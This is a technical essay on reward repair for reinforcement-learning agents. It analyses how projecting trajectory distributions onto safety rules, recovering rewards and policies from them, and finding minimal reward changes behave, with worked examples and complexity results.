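Ghosh and colleagues allow a reward repair only if every violating trajectory has probability 0 in the repaired model and every compliant trajectory keeps its original probability. They repeat the second requirement when they explain the formula for Q, and the same statement appears in SRI International's patent.

The two requirements can't both hold if the original model gives rule-breaking trajectories any probability, so the definition, read literally, allows no repair for any model that needs one. In the three-route example, the detour and staying put would keep their probabilities of 0.245 and 0.090 and the forbidden route would have 0, so the total would be 0.335 instead of 1.

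The formula for Q doesn't have this fault, because dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If all the compliant trajectories have zero penalty, this division raises their probabilities by the same factor, which for the robot approaches 1/0.335 ≈ 2.99 as λ grows. Their relative probabilities stay the same, so the detour remains about 2.7 times as likely as staying put.

Researchers who study the reverse problem, inferring unknown constraints from observed behaviour, state the limiting model correctly. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known reward and look for the constraint that makes a set of demonstrations most likely. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) writes the same model with a separate, smaller normalising constant for the constrained case. *X-MEN*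 (2022) extends the model from forbidden states and actions to rules about whole trajectories. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the maximum-entropy approach is among the most studied for deterministic environments.

The inference works only because compliant trajectories become more probable. Suppose an observer sees the robot take the detour ten times. If the zone is forbidden, each detour is 2.99 times as likely as it would otherwise be, so the ten together are about 57,000 times as likely, which is strong evidence for the constraint. If compliant trajectories kept their absolute probabilities, the observer would learn nothing, because the observations would be equally likely with and without the constraint. Scobee and Sastry therefore choose the constraint that removes the most probability from the original model without ruling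 out any demonstration.

Keeping relative probabilities is a sensible default for a minimal repair, but the projection then adds no preference among compliant trajectories beyond the one in the original reward. The probability that the robot does nothing triples, from 9% to 27%. A route that passes just outside the zone gains by the same factor as one that stays far away, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to write it into the rule.

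### Improbable violations and a compliant optimum

Reward repair is defined in terms of the optimal policy, while the projection controls trajectory probabilities under a randomised policy. At λ = 1.5, the forbidden route has an adjusted return of 1.5 and the detour has a return of 2. A robot that always takes the best route now takes the detour and never breaks the rule, but one that follows the maximum-entropy model still enters the zone 30.7% of the time.

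A distribution can also satisfy a probability bound on rule-breaking when the optimal policy breaks the rule. Suppose there are 1,000 different detours, each with a return of 2, and one forbidden route with a return of 3. Each detour is less likely than the forbidden route, but together the detours have nearly all the probability, and the forbidden route has only e/(e + 1,000), or about 0.27%. The original distribution already satisfies a 1% bound, so a projection with that bound changes nothing, but the optimal policy still takes the forbidden route every time.

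When transitions are deterministic and the same penalty λ applies to every violation, the optimal policy complies once λ exceeds the best violating return minus the best compliant return, which is 1 in both examples. The two tests differ because the violation probability depends on all the trajectories, including how many violate and how many comply.

In Scobee and Sastry's version of the trajectory model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × return). At β = 0 the agent ignores the reward, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. With adjusted returns of 1.5, 2 and 1, the violation probability is 30.7% at β = 1, 7.5% at β = 5 and 0.7% at β = 10. The repair is the same in each case, so the probability falls only because the agent is assumed to choose the better route more reliably.

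Multiplying every return by 10 has the same effect as setting β to 10. It leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it changes P and therefore the projection. A penalty such as λ = 3 can therefore be interpreted only once the designer has set the reward's scale. Ghosh and colleagues learn the reward from demonstrations using this model, so the scale depends on how consistently the demonstrators chose high-return trajectories. If the reward is written by hand, the designer has to choose the scale.

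In deterministic environments, the conflict disappears as the penalty on every violation goes to infinity, because no violating trajectory remains for either kind of agent. With any finite penalty, the designer needs to check the policy that the robot will actually follow.

### Computing the projection for rules about time

The formula requires a truth value for every trajectory, and there are usually too many trajectories to list. For example, a robot that chooses among four actions at each of 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible action sequences.

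For some rules, there is no need to list the trajectories. Ganchev and colleagues show that if the constraints break up into the same local pieces as the model, so does the projection. A penalty for each step in the forbidden zone breaks up this way because it depends only on the state at that step, so standard step-by-step algorithms can compute the projection. A rule about the past does not. Ganchev and colleagues note that strictly requiring a verb in every sentence would ruin the simple structure of their model, because the calculation at each word would depend on whether a verb occurs elsewhere. The rule about washing before entering the lab causes the same difficulty, and the product MDP solves it by making the violation a property of a single state.

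For first-order rules, which can set conditions on "every" or "some" object or step, Ghosh and colleagues suggest sampling trajectories from the MDP. This works badly when compliance is rare. If one trajectory in 10,000 complies, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no compliant trajectory. Reweighting such a sample with equal penalties leaves it unchanged.

For linear temporal logic (LTL), the paper proposes using a parametric model checker such as PRISM to turn the formula into propositional constraints, which contain no time operators, but it doesn't explain how this would work. According to SRI International's patent, a parametric model checker expresses the probability of reaching certain states in terms of the model's unknown parameters. That is useful for model repair, but it doesn't determine whether each trajectory satisfies a rule. The paper's conclusion lists LTL among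 desired future extensions, and the patent limits the rules for reward repair to propositional and first-order logic. The claim to cover LTL is better understood as a plan, although the product construction offers a way to carry it out.

A formula in probabilistic computation tree logic, such as Pr≤0.01[F collision], can't be used directly as φ, because no single trajectory makes it true or false. The designer can instead use "no collision occurs" as the rule and limit its expected violation to 1%, as in Ganchev and colleagues' version.

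### Experimental evidence

Ghosh and colleagues report no experiment with the projection. Their only study of reward repair, the one with the car, adjusts the reward weights directly. They also use the letter Q in that study, but there it stands for the value of an action in a state.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which a neural network labels the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The rules describe which labels may follow one another and how items in a list should match. Trained on labelled text alone, the network scored 89.55 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. Hu and colleagues trained a second network on the same task, but also had it imitate, throughout training, its own current predictions after they were projected onto the rules. This network scored 91.18 when its final predictions were also projected onto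 the rules, and 89.93 when they were not, which is less than a quarter of the improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to rules that link neighbouring words and separate examples, which the projection can enforce jointly.

This result supports using the projection to impose rules on a distribution, but it also shows a risk for reward repair. A robot acts from a reward or policy fitted to the projected distribution, and the fitting may lose much of what the projection achieved.

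## Recovering a reward function and a policy from the repaired distribution

The projection Q gives a probability to each whole trajectory, but a controller has to choose an action in each state, so it needs either a reward function to optimise or a policy to follow. The designer can derive both from Q exactly when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, a policy taken directly from Q can break the rule almost as often as the original policy did.

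### What the 2018 paper and the patent propose

Ghosh and colleagues say in one sentence that, once they have Q, they estimate the new reward R′ from the trajectory probabilities that correspond to each transition in the model. SRI International's patent adds that the method substitutes the maximum-entropy trajectory formula into the formula for Q, calculates Q for every transition, and uses the result as the value of R′ for each combination of state, action and next state. Neither source gives an algorithm or an example for this step.

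The paper and the patent also require R′ to be a weighted sum of the same state features as the old reward, with only the weights changed. This is hard to reconcile with the patent's recipe, which produces a table with a separate number for each state, action and next state. Such a table can represent any reward that depends on a single transition, whereas a weighted sum of three features has only three numbers to adjust. Neither document explains what to do if no weights reproduce the table, if the rule depends on the past, or if transitions are random.

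### The repaired reward when transitions are deterministic

If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a permitted trajectory U depends only on its return, and the projection has the same effect as subtracting the total penalty c(U) from that return. Any reward function that lowers the return of every trajectory U by c(U) therefore reproduces Q. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change Q, because the constant cancels in the rescaling.

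Suppose one safety rule carries a single penalty λ. Every violating trajectory first breaks the rule at exactly one step, so the repaired reward is the old reward minus λ at that step and the old reward everywhere else. If the rule has one grounding per step, the designer instead subtracts λ at every step that breaks it.

Another solution is to subtract λ at the end of each violating trajectory. This gives the same returns and the same Q, although a learning algorithm would receive the penalty later. The 2018 model uses undiscounted returns, and discounting would weaken the penalty. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of λ at step 20 lowers the discounted return by only 0.12λ, so the designer would need a penalty of about 8λ there to lower it by λ.

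### When the rule depends on the past

A reward that depends only on the current room, action and next room can't reproduce Q for the rule about washing before entering the lab. Consider four trajectories that start in the corridor:

| Next three rooms | Keeps the rule? | Required change in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshop, corridor, lab | No | −λ |
| Washroom, corridor, corridor | Yes | 0 |
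| Workshop, corridor, corridor | Yes | 0 |
| Washroom, corridor, lab | Yes | 0 |

The top two trajectories together contain the same moves, at the same time steps, as the bottom two, so the two pairs have equal total returns whatever reward the designer gives to each move. The repair has to lower the top pair's total by λ and leave the bottom pair's total unchanged, which is impossible unless λ is zero.

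The product MDP removes the obstacle by recording whether the robot needs to wash. The designer should put the penalty on the transition that changes the memory to "violated". If the penalty is on the state (lab, violated) instead, the robot receives it again for every further step it spends in the lab, because the memory never changes back.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, face a harder version of this problem. They infer an unknown rule from demonstrations, so they can't know in advance which parts of the past to record. Recording the whole past makes the number of states grow exponentially with episode length. They avoid this by using binary decision diagrams, a compressed way to store yes-or-no functions, and prove that the diagram grows at most linearly with episode length. In reward repair, the designer already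 has the rule, so the automaton derived from it records everything needed.

### What Markov rewards can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether such rewards can express three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each type, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

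In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes the four single-direction policies better than all others. As with washing, the state lacks information about the past, and adding the agent's last direction to the state would supply it.

Another example, which does not depend on history, has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, so the two policies that use the same action in both states are also optimal.

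Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Compute how often, with discounting, each acceptable policy visits each state. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
2. Write each policy's value as its visits multiplied by the unknown rewards, which makes the value linear in the rewards.
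3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and beat the others by the largest possible margin.

If the largest margin is positive, the program returns the reward; otherwise, no such reward exists. The running time grows with the number of acceptable policies, which can be very large, since ten states with three actions each already allow 59,049 deterministic policies.

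These impossibility results don't rule out reward repair, because a designer who wants a compliant optimal policy doesn't need every compliant policy to be optimal. In the two-state example, a reward can easily make one of the two acceptable policies the only optimal one. The projection is more demanding, because it fixes the relative probability of every pair of compliant trajectories. The washing example shows that a Markov reward may be unable to reproduce these relative probabilities without added memory.

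Abel and colleagues ran random tests on small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets of acceptable policies that had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They also tested a designed reward on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were two very cautious ones that never move towards the fire from a neighbouring cell. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them under the designed reward, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to policies that matched the acceptable ones slightly less well.

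Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who repairs a reward for one environment should therefore check again that the optimal policy respects the specification before using the reward in another.

Abel and colleagues hoped for a precise description of every inexpressible task but did not give one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three narrower classes of task: those with several objectives, those that depend on attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

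### When the reward has to use the old features

Requiring R′ to use the old features is a much tighter restriction. If an allowed state and a forbidden state have the same features, every choice of weights gives them the same reward, so R′ can't penalize the forbidden state without also penalizing the allowed one. Adding memory to the state doesn't help unless the features also change.

Repair can fail even when the routes have different feature values. Suppose the only feature in the three-route example is progress, which equals 3 for the forbidden route, 2 for the detour and 1 for staying put. The reward is a weight θ times progress, and θ is originally 1. The forbidden route is best for any positive θ, staying put is best for any negative θ, and all three are equal when θ = 0, so no weight makes the detour the single best route.

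A designer could still fit θ to the projection Q by maximum likelihood. With an infinite penalty, Q gives the detour 73.1% and staying put 26.9%, so its average progress is 1.73. The fit sets θ to about −0.42, which gives the same average. Although the projection had removed every violation, a robot that follows the maximum-entropy model under the fitted reward enters the forbidden zone 20.8% of the time. A robot that maximises that reward stays put.

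The remedy is to add a feature that equals 1 when a violation first occurs and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −λ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that requiring a linear reward is no restriction when the designer can freely choose the features, since a feature can itself be a reward. Ghosh and colleagues don't allow this, and they limit the length of the weight vector to 1. Even with the extra feature, that limit would cap the penalty at 1, which leaves the robot in the forbidden zone 42.2% of the time. They don't seem to have enforced the limit in their car study, where the learned weights have a length of 1.30.

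### A policy without a new reward

A designer who needs only a policy can skip the reward. Let π(a | s) be the original policy. Let h(s) be the probability that the rest of the trajectory complies when the agent follows π from state s, and let h(s, a) be the same probability when it takes action a first. Bayes' rule gives the conditioned policy:

new probability of a in s = π(a | s) × h(s, a) / h(s)

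*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives a formula of this form for a model in which each step's reward sets the probability that the step is "optimal". Replacing "optimal" with "compliant" gives the version here. The designer computes h backwards from the end of the trajectory, starting with 0 for violations and 1 for compliant endings, and averages over actions and outcomes at each earlier step. For a finite λ, the expected value of exp(−penalty) replaces the probability of compliance.

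In the three-route example, this formula gives the same probabilities as the projection. In a longer task, conditioning can also change earlier choices. Suppose the original policy sends a robot left or right with equal probability. The right-hand room is safe, but from the left-hand room the policy enters the forbidden zone 80% of the time. Then h is 0.2 after going left, 1 after going right and 0.6 at the start, so the conditioned policy goes left with probability 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or 17%. It goes left less often, even though it would never enter the zone from there, because conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of compliant trajectories and the original policy went left and stayed out of the zone only 10% of the time.

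A designer who still needs a reward function can use the logarithm of the conditioned policy. When transitions are deterministic, the sum of these logarithms along a trajectory is the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under Q, so this reward reproduces Q exactly. This is one way to carry out the patent's recipe, provided that λ is finite, because an infinite λ would make the reward for a forbidden action minus infinity.

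### Why random transitions break the method

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The risky action has a reward of 2 and crashes half the time, while the safe action has a reward of 0 and never crashes. Under the maximum-entropy model, the agent picks the risky action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and crashes 44% of the time.

Conditioning on "no crash" removes the trajectory in which the risky action ends badly. The remaining weights are 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 for the risky action without a crash and 1 for the safe action, so the conditioned policy picks the risky action with probability 3.69/4.69 ≈ 0.79. This policy never crashes under Q, but in reality the risky action still leads to a crash half the time, so the true crash rate is about 39%.

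The projection has changed both how the agent acts and how the environment's coin lands. Under Q, the coin always lands favorably after the risky action. The agent can't control the coin, so most of the apparent improvement disappears when it acts in the real environment.

The same error can arise without any projection. A designer might log many runs of the original policy, delete every run that crashed, and train a new policy to imitate the rest. The risky action appears in 79% of the remaining runs, and the new policy learns to take it because the runs in which it led to a crash were deleted.

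Conditioning is even less useful when the risks are small. If one route has a 2% risk and another has 1%, conditioning multiplies the odds of choosing the riskier one by 0.98/0.99, which hardly changes them.

Levine traces the problem to the way that exact inference values an action. Instead of the expected value of the next state, it uses the logarithm of the expected exponential of that value:

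action value = reward + ln E[exp(value of next state)]

Good outcomes dominate this average. In the crash example, an infinite penalty on crashing lowers the value of the risky action only from 2 to 2 + ln 0.5, or about 1.31. Levine describes the resulting agent as believing it has some control over the dynamics, and warns that it may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia similarly call the agent overly optimistic. In their example of a robot on a windy grid, the model would underweight the chance of slipping, so it would not predict that the robot corrects its course after a slip.

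The original distribution P can already contain the same distortion. Suppose a ticket wins 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise loses 5, and the alternative is a certain 3. The ticket is worth −4.85 on average. But its winning trajectory has a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, compared with e³ ≈ 20 for the certain reward, so under the trajectory formula the agent buys the ticket 92% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by a large number makes the agent a better optimiser in a deterministic environment, but it makes this distortion worse. In the limit, the agent judges every action by its best possible outcome.

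### Keeping the transitions fixed

The correction is to look for the closest distribution to Q among those that a policy can actually produce with the true transition probabilities. Levine shows that the solution replaces the optimistic average with an ordinary expectation:

- action value = reward + E[value of next state]
- state value = ln of the sum over actions of exp(action value)
- probability of an action = exp(action value − state value)

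For reward repair, the reward in these equations is the old reward minus λ at the first violation, so the deterministic formula for R′ still holds, but the designer computes the agent's behaviour from it differently. In the crash example, the risky action now has a value of 2 − λ/2. At λ = 10 this is −3, so the agent picks the risky action with probability e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 1), or 4.7%, and crashes 2.4% of the time.

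| Penalty λ | Crash rate under Q | True crash rate of the policy taken from Q | True crash rate with transitions fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 39.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 39.3% | 2.4% |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 39.3% | 0.02% |

The earlier formula for the penalty needed to meet a violation bound no longer applies. For a bound of 1%, it gives λ ≈ 4.4, but with the transitions fixed, the agent would still crash about 23% of the time. The correct penalty is about 11.8. An agent that always takes the best action switches to the safe one when λ exceeds 4, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in crash probability. This threshold is high when the risks are close. For example, if one route has a 2% risk and another has a 1% risk, and the riskier route's return is higher by 1, the agent switches to the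 safer route only when λ exceeds 100.

The correction is older than reward repair. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) criticised how the 2008 paper that introduced the maximum-entropy trajectory formula treated random transitions. An agent learns the outcome of a transition only after acting, so future states should not influence earlier actions. The 2010 paper instead maximises causal entropy, which measures how uncertain each action is given only the states and actions up to that point. It proves that the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-loss, among policies that use only the information available at each step. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops the theory further and applies it to more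 than 100,000 miles of taxi driving. The correction is now standard, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it along with the risk-seeking error.

The causal method recovers a reward by matching average features, such as how often the agent takes the risky action and how often it crashes. Its theorem assumes that some policy can achieve these averages. The method works well when the averages come from real behaviour. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested it on five imperfect demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter, and the controller optimised for the recovered cost did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. In the crash example, however, the agent under Q takes the risky action 79% of the time and never crashes, which no policy can achieve. The designer should therefore add the penalty to the reward first and then compute the policy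 with the true transitions, without fitting anything to Q.

### Forbidding actions instead of penalising them

With the transitions fixed, an infinite penalty removes every action that could lead to a violation. This is too strict when every action carries some risk. In the corridor example, both passages to the washroom have a small chance of taking the robot into the lab, so an infinite penalty would make every option infinitely bad and leave no way to choose between them.

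McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, limit risk instead. They extend Scobee and Sastry's constraint-inference method, which they say works only for deterministic systems. In their model, an action is available only if its chance of leading to a forbidden state at the next step is at most ψ, and the agent follows the causal-entropy policy over the available actions. When they infer ψ from demonstrations, they keep it high enough that every state has an available action. In a simulated grid world where moves went astray 10% of the time, their algorithm recovered the true constraints from 100 demonstrations in five rounds, but the sixth constraint it added was wrong.

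The limit ψ either removes an action or allows it. In the crash example, any value below 0.5 removes the risky action completely, and any higher value leaves the agent choosing it 88% of the time. The limit applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one violation, so a designer whose specification covers the whole trajectory still has to compute the total risk.

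## Finding the smallest reward change that makes the optimal policy comply

If the agent always takes the best action, the designer can ignore trajectory probabilities and compare the long-run values of actions directly. The designer looks for the smallest reward change that makes an allowed action worth more than every forbidden one. When the designer has chosen which compliant policy the agent should follow, this is a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It becomes much harder when any compliant policy is acceptable and the designer wants the one that needs the smallest reward change.

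### Repair by inequality

The long-run value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

where the value of a state is the value of the best action there. (Q stands for action values in this section, not for the projected distribution.) The repair has to achieve

Q(s, allowed action) ≥ Q(s, forbidden action) + margin

Suppose a robot at a junction can take a forbidden shortcut, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the task, or an allowed route, which gives 0 at the first step and 4 at the second. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut has a value of 5 and the allowed route has a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. For the allowed route to be better by a margin of 0.1, the repair has to raise its value relative to the shortcut's by 1.5.

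The designer could lower the shortcut's reward by 1.5. If the size of a repair is the square root of the sum of squared changes, the smallest repair instead lowers the shortcut's reward by 0.53, raises the reward for the first step of the allowed route by 0.53 and raises the reward for the second step by 0.48, for a size of 0.89. The second step's reward changes less because discounting makes each unit of it worth only 0.9 at the junction. In general, the smallest repair of a single linear inequality changes each reward in proportion to its effect on the inequality. Its size is the shortfall divided by the length of the vector of effects, here 1.5/√(1 + 1 + 0.81).

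If the size of a repair is instead measured by the sum of absolute changes, spreading the change across rewards has no advantage. The smallest repair then changes only the rewards with the largest effect and has size 1.5.

The margin is necessary mathematically as well as practically. If the allowed action only has to be strictly better, there is no smallest repair, because the designer can always make a smaller change that brings the actions closer to a tie.

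### The car and the van

Ghosh and colleagues applied this method to a car overtaking a van. States S0 to S4 are successive positions in the right lane, with the van at S2 and the end of the manoeuvre at S4. States S5 to S9 are the positions beside them in the left lane. The car enters S10 if it leaves the road or fails to return to the right lane in time, and it cannot leave that state. The car can go forward, change to the left lane or change to the right.

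An expert's demonstration goes forward to S1, left to S6, forward to S8, right to S3 and forward to S4. From this, inverse reinforcement learning produced the reward

0.38 × lane + 0.29 × distance from the nearest unsafe state + 1.21 × (1 if the state is S4, otherwise 0)

The optimal policy under this reward drives into the van from S1. Ghosh and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest change in the three weights that makes Q(S1, left) greater than Q(S1, forward). The solution raises the distance weight from 0.29 to 0.39 and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

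| State | Expert | Before the repair | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S0 | Forward | Left | Left |
| S1 | Left | Forward | Left |
| S8 | Right | Forward | Right |
| S9 | Not visited | Right | Right |
| All others | Forward where visited | Forward | Forward |

The repair makes the learned policy agree with the expert in S1 and S8. The expert's demonstration already obeyed the rule, so the error came from fitting the reward to the demonstration, and the constraint restored the demonstrated behavior. This case is therefore weaker evidence about repair when the demonstrators break the rule.

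The paper doesn't explain why the learned reward favoured driving into the van. One likely reason is that a collision doesn't end the journey in this model. S2 has the same three actions as its neighbours, and both policies drive forward from it. The route through the van reaches S4 from S1 in three moves, while the route around it takes five.

The unrepaired policy already changes lanes in S0, so the car reaches S1 only if it starts there or a lane change fails. If every action succeeds and the layout is as the expert's route implies, the unrepaired policy takes the car from S0 through S5, S6, S7, S8 and S9 to S4. The repaired policy takes it through S3 instead of S9, which also makes six moves.

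The repaired weights have a length of 1.33. Like the learned weights, they exceed the paper's limit of 1, so the printed values don't solve the problem as the paper states it. The excess doesn't undermine the claim that the repaired policy is safe, because dividing all the weights by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The paper's |θ* − θ| could mean either kind of distance, but the sum of absolute changes seems more likely because only one weight changed. Minimizing the sum of squared changes would normally alter every weight whose feature differs between the two routes, and these routes differ in lane as well as in distance from danger. The paper doesn't give the feature values or the discount factor, so readers can't check this by recomputing the repair.

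The constraint covers one pair of actions in one state. The car could also hit the van by moving right from S7, and the optimisation does not prevent this, although the repaired policy happens to go forward there. A general method needs an inequality for every forbidden action in every state where the agent might take it.

### Inducing one chosen policy

The inequalities are easy to write once the designer has chosen a target policy. As in Abel and colleagues' test, a policy's value is linear in the rewards, and the designer only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it by a single action. This gives one linear inequality for each alternative action in each state.

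Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, used such inequalities for what they call policy teaching. An interested party, such as a teacher or an online shop, offers somebody else incentives that make the party's desired policy the best one for that person. Their linear program minimises the expected discounted payment, subject to a budget, a margin in favour of the target policy and the requirement that no incentive is negative.

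They attach rewards to states, as Ghosh and colleagues do, and note that some policies then can't be made strictly optimal. For example, if an agent can stay or move in each of two rooms, staying is strictly better in both only if each room has a higher reward than the other. Assigning rewards to state-action pairs instead removes the problem.

Someone who repairs a robot's reward knows what the robot currently maximises, but a teacher doesn't know exactly what a student wants. Zhang and Parkes handle this by guessing the agent's reward, offering the incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observing the response. If the agent doesn't adopt the target policy, the guess was wrong, and the response usually rules out many other candidates too. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which this search converges in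 a logarithmic number of rounds.

The linear program also assumes that the agent plans perfectly. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies rewards that the designer updates as the agent learns. In one of its proofs, the agent starts by choosing among all actions at random. The designer gives the worst action the lowest permitted reward and every other action the highest, and the agent drops the worst action. Repeating this removes the unwanted actions one at a time until only the target is left. The procedure uses only these two extreme rewards, so it is not designed to keep the reward close to the original.

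### Permitting any compliant policy

A safety rule usually excludes some behaviour and leaves the rest open, so many policies comply. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, formulated the repair problem for this case. The designer lists the allowed actions in each state. A policy is admissible if it takes an allowed action in every state that it has a positive chance of visiting. The designer then looks for the new reward R′ that

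minimises the distance between R′ and R − w × (the agent's score under the original reward R)

subject to every near-optimal deterministic policy under R′ being admissible

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The score is the expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, which makes it a weighted average of the rewards per step. The weight w (λ in the paper) sets how much the designer cares about the original task. A policy is "near-optimal" if its score is within ε of the best, and if several policies qualify, the agent is assumed to pick the one that is worst for the designer. An optimal repair exists whenever at least one policy is admissible.

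Under this definition, the car already complies without a repair when it starts from S0, but a repair might still be necessary if a policy that hits the van scored within ε of the best policy.

This problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it could also be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an objective value within a certain factor of the minimum, and that factor grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. This holds even with w = 0, when the designer cares only about the size of the change.

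The proof turns a covering puzzle into a repair problem. In a small example, a robot may be at any of six junctions. The allowed paths from each junction lead to shared stations, but they don't beat a forbidden shortcut by the required margin. Each station is reachable from three junctions, so raising its reward by 1 fixes all three. If all six junctions can be covered by two stations, raising the reward at both completes the repair with a change whose Euclidean norm is only √2, or about 1.41.

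The construction blocks easier solutions in two ways. The model contains many copies of each junction, so fixing junctions one by one requires a large total reward change. In one place, a forbidden action also leads to a random station, and raising the rewards of too many stations would make that action attractive. A small repair therefore exists only if some set of stations covers every junction exactly once, and deciding whether such a set exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

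In the repair problem, one changed reward can help in several states at once, so the action that needs the smallest reward change in one state depends on the actions chosen in the others. Ordinary planning algorithms can build the best policy from the best choice in each state. This lets them search efficiently even when two allowed actions in each of 30 states give more than a billion policies. The large number of admissible policies therefore isn't enough to explain why repair is difficult.

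Zhang and Parkes had found a similar difference in another 2008 paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*. In that paper, the interested party has no target policy and wants to induce the most valuable behaviour it can within a limited budget. They proved this problem NP-hard by reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item corresponds to an action that is worse for the agent but benefits the interested party. They solved instances with up to 20 states and five actions by mixed integer programming, which adds yes-or-no variables for the agent's choices to a linear program.

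### When the designer pays for each action

*Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses a different measure of cost, the expected total payment to an agent, which makes the search for a cheap compliant policy tractable. A principal pays the agent each time it takes an encouraged action. The principal wants to minimise the expected total payment while making the agent's optimal policy satisfy a temporal-logic formula with the highest achievable probability. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time if the principal knows the agent's reward and how many steps ahead it plans.

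The smallest bonus that makes an action uniquely best is the value of the best action minus the value of the desired one, plus a tiny margin. For the robot with three routes, this is just over 1 for the detour and just over 2 for staying put. Such a bonus raises the desired action only slightly above the agent's best alternative, so the value of each state hardly changes, and a bonus in one state doesn't alter the bonus the principal must add elsewhere. The total is the sum of the bonuses along the agent's path, and finding the compliant policy with the smallest total is a planning problem that a series of linear programs can solve.

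Banihashem and colleagues count each changed reward once, however often the agent collects it. Sharing changes can therefore reduce the total, which makes their problem hard. Neither this measure nor expected payments is obviously right for a robot, which isn't actually paid. A designer who wants as few edits as possible to a reward table has reason to use theirs, while one who mainly wants a computable answer could use expected payments.

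Savas and colleagues cover only co-safe formulas, which a finite trajectory can show to be true. "Stay out of the zone until reaching the dock" is co-safe, but "never enter the zone" is not. They also make the important assumption that the principal knows the agent's reward. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) examines a principal who doesn't know what motivates the agent and wants to limit the worst-case cost of leading it to a set of target states. That problem is PSPACE-hard, and therefore also NP-hard.

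### One state in closed form

The repair problem of Banihashem and colleagues also becomes easy if actions do not affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In each state, the allowed action with the highest original reward needs the smallest reward change to become optimal.

Suppose there is one state with two forbidden actions worth 10 and 8 and one allowed action worth 6, and the designer wants a margin of 1. The solution lowers every competing reward above some threshold x to exactly x and raises the allowed action to x + 1. The threshold is the value at which the total reduction equals the increase:

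(10 − x) + (8 − x) = (x + 1) − 6

This gives x = 23/3, or about 7.67.

| Repair | First forbidden action | Second forbidden action | Allowed action | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Smallest change | 7.67 | 7.67 | 8.67 | 3.56 |
| Raise only the allowed action | 10 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Lower only the forbidden actions | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.83 |

The smallest change has size √(2.33² + 0.33² + 2.67²). An additional forbidden action with a reward of 5 would keep that reward, since 5 is already below the threshold.

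The smallest repair gives the allowed action a reward of 8.67, although it is worth 6 in the original task. A designer who monitors the agent's performance should therefore keep measuring it with the original reward. Lowering only the rewards for forbidden actions requires a larger change but leaves the reward for compliant behaviour accurate.

### A surrogate for the general case

For general MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues replace the hard problem with a surrogate. The designer picks an admissible policy and finds a reward under which every near-optimal policy behaves the same way in the states that policy visits. For each candidate policy, this is close to the convex problem of inducing a chosen target. The surrogate is still NP-hard because the designer has to choose the candidate, but the designer can now search over policies instead of reward functions.

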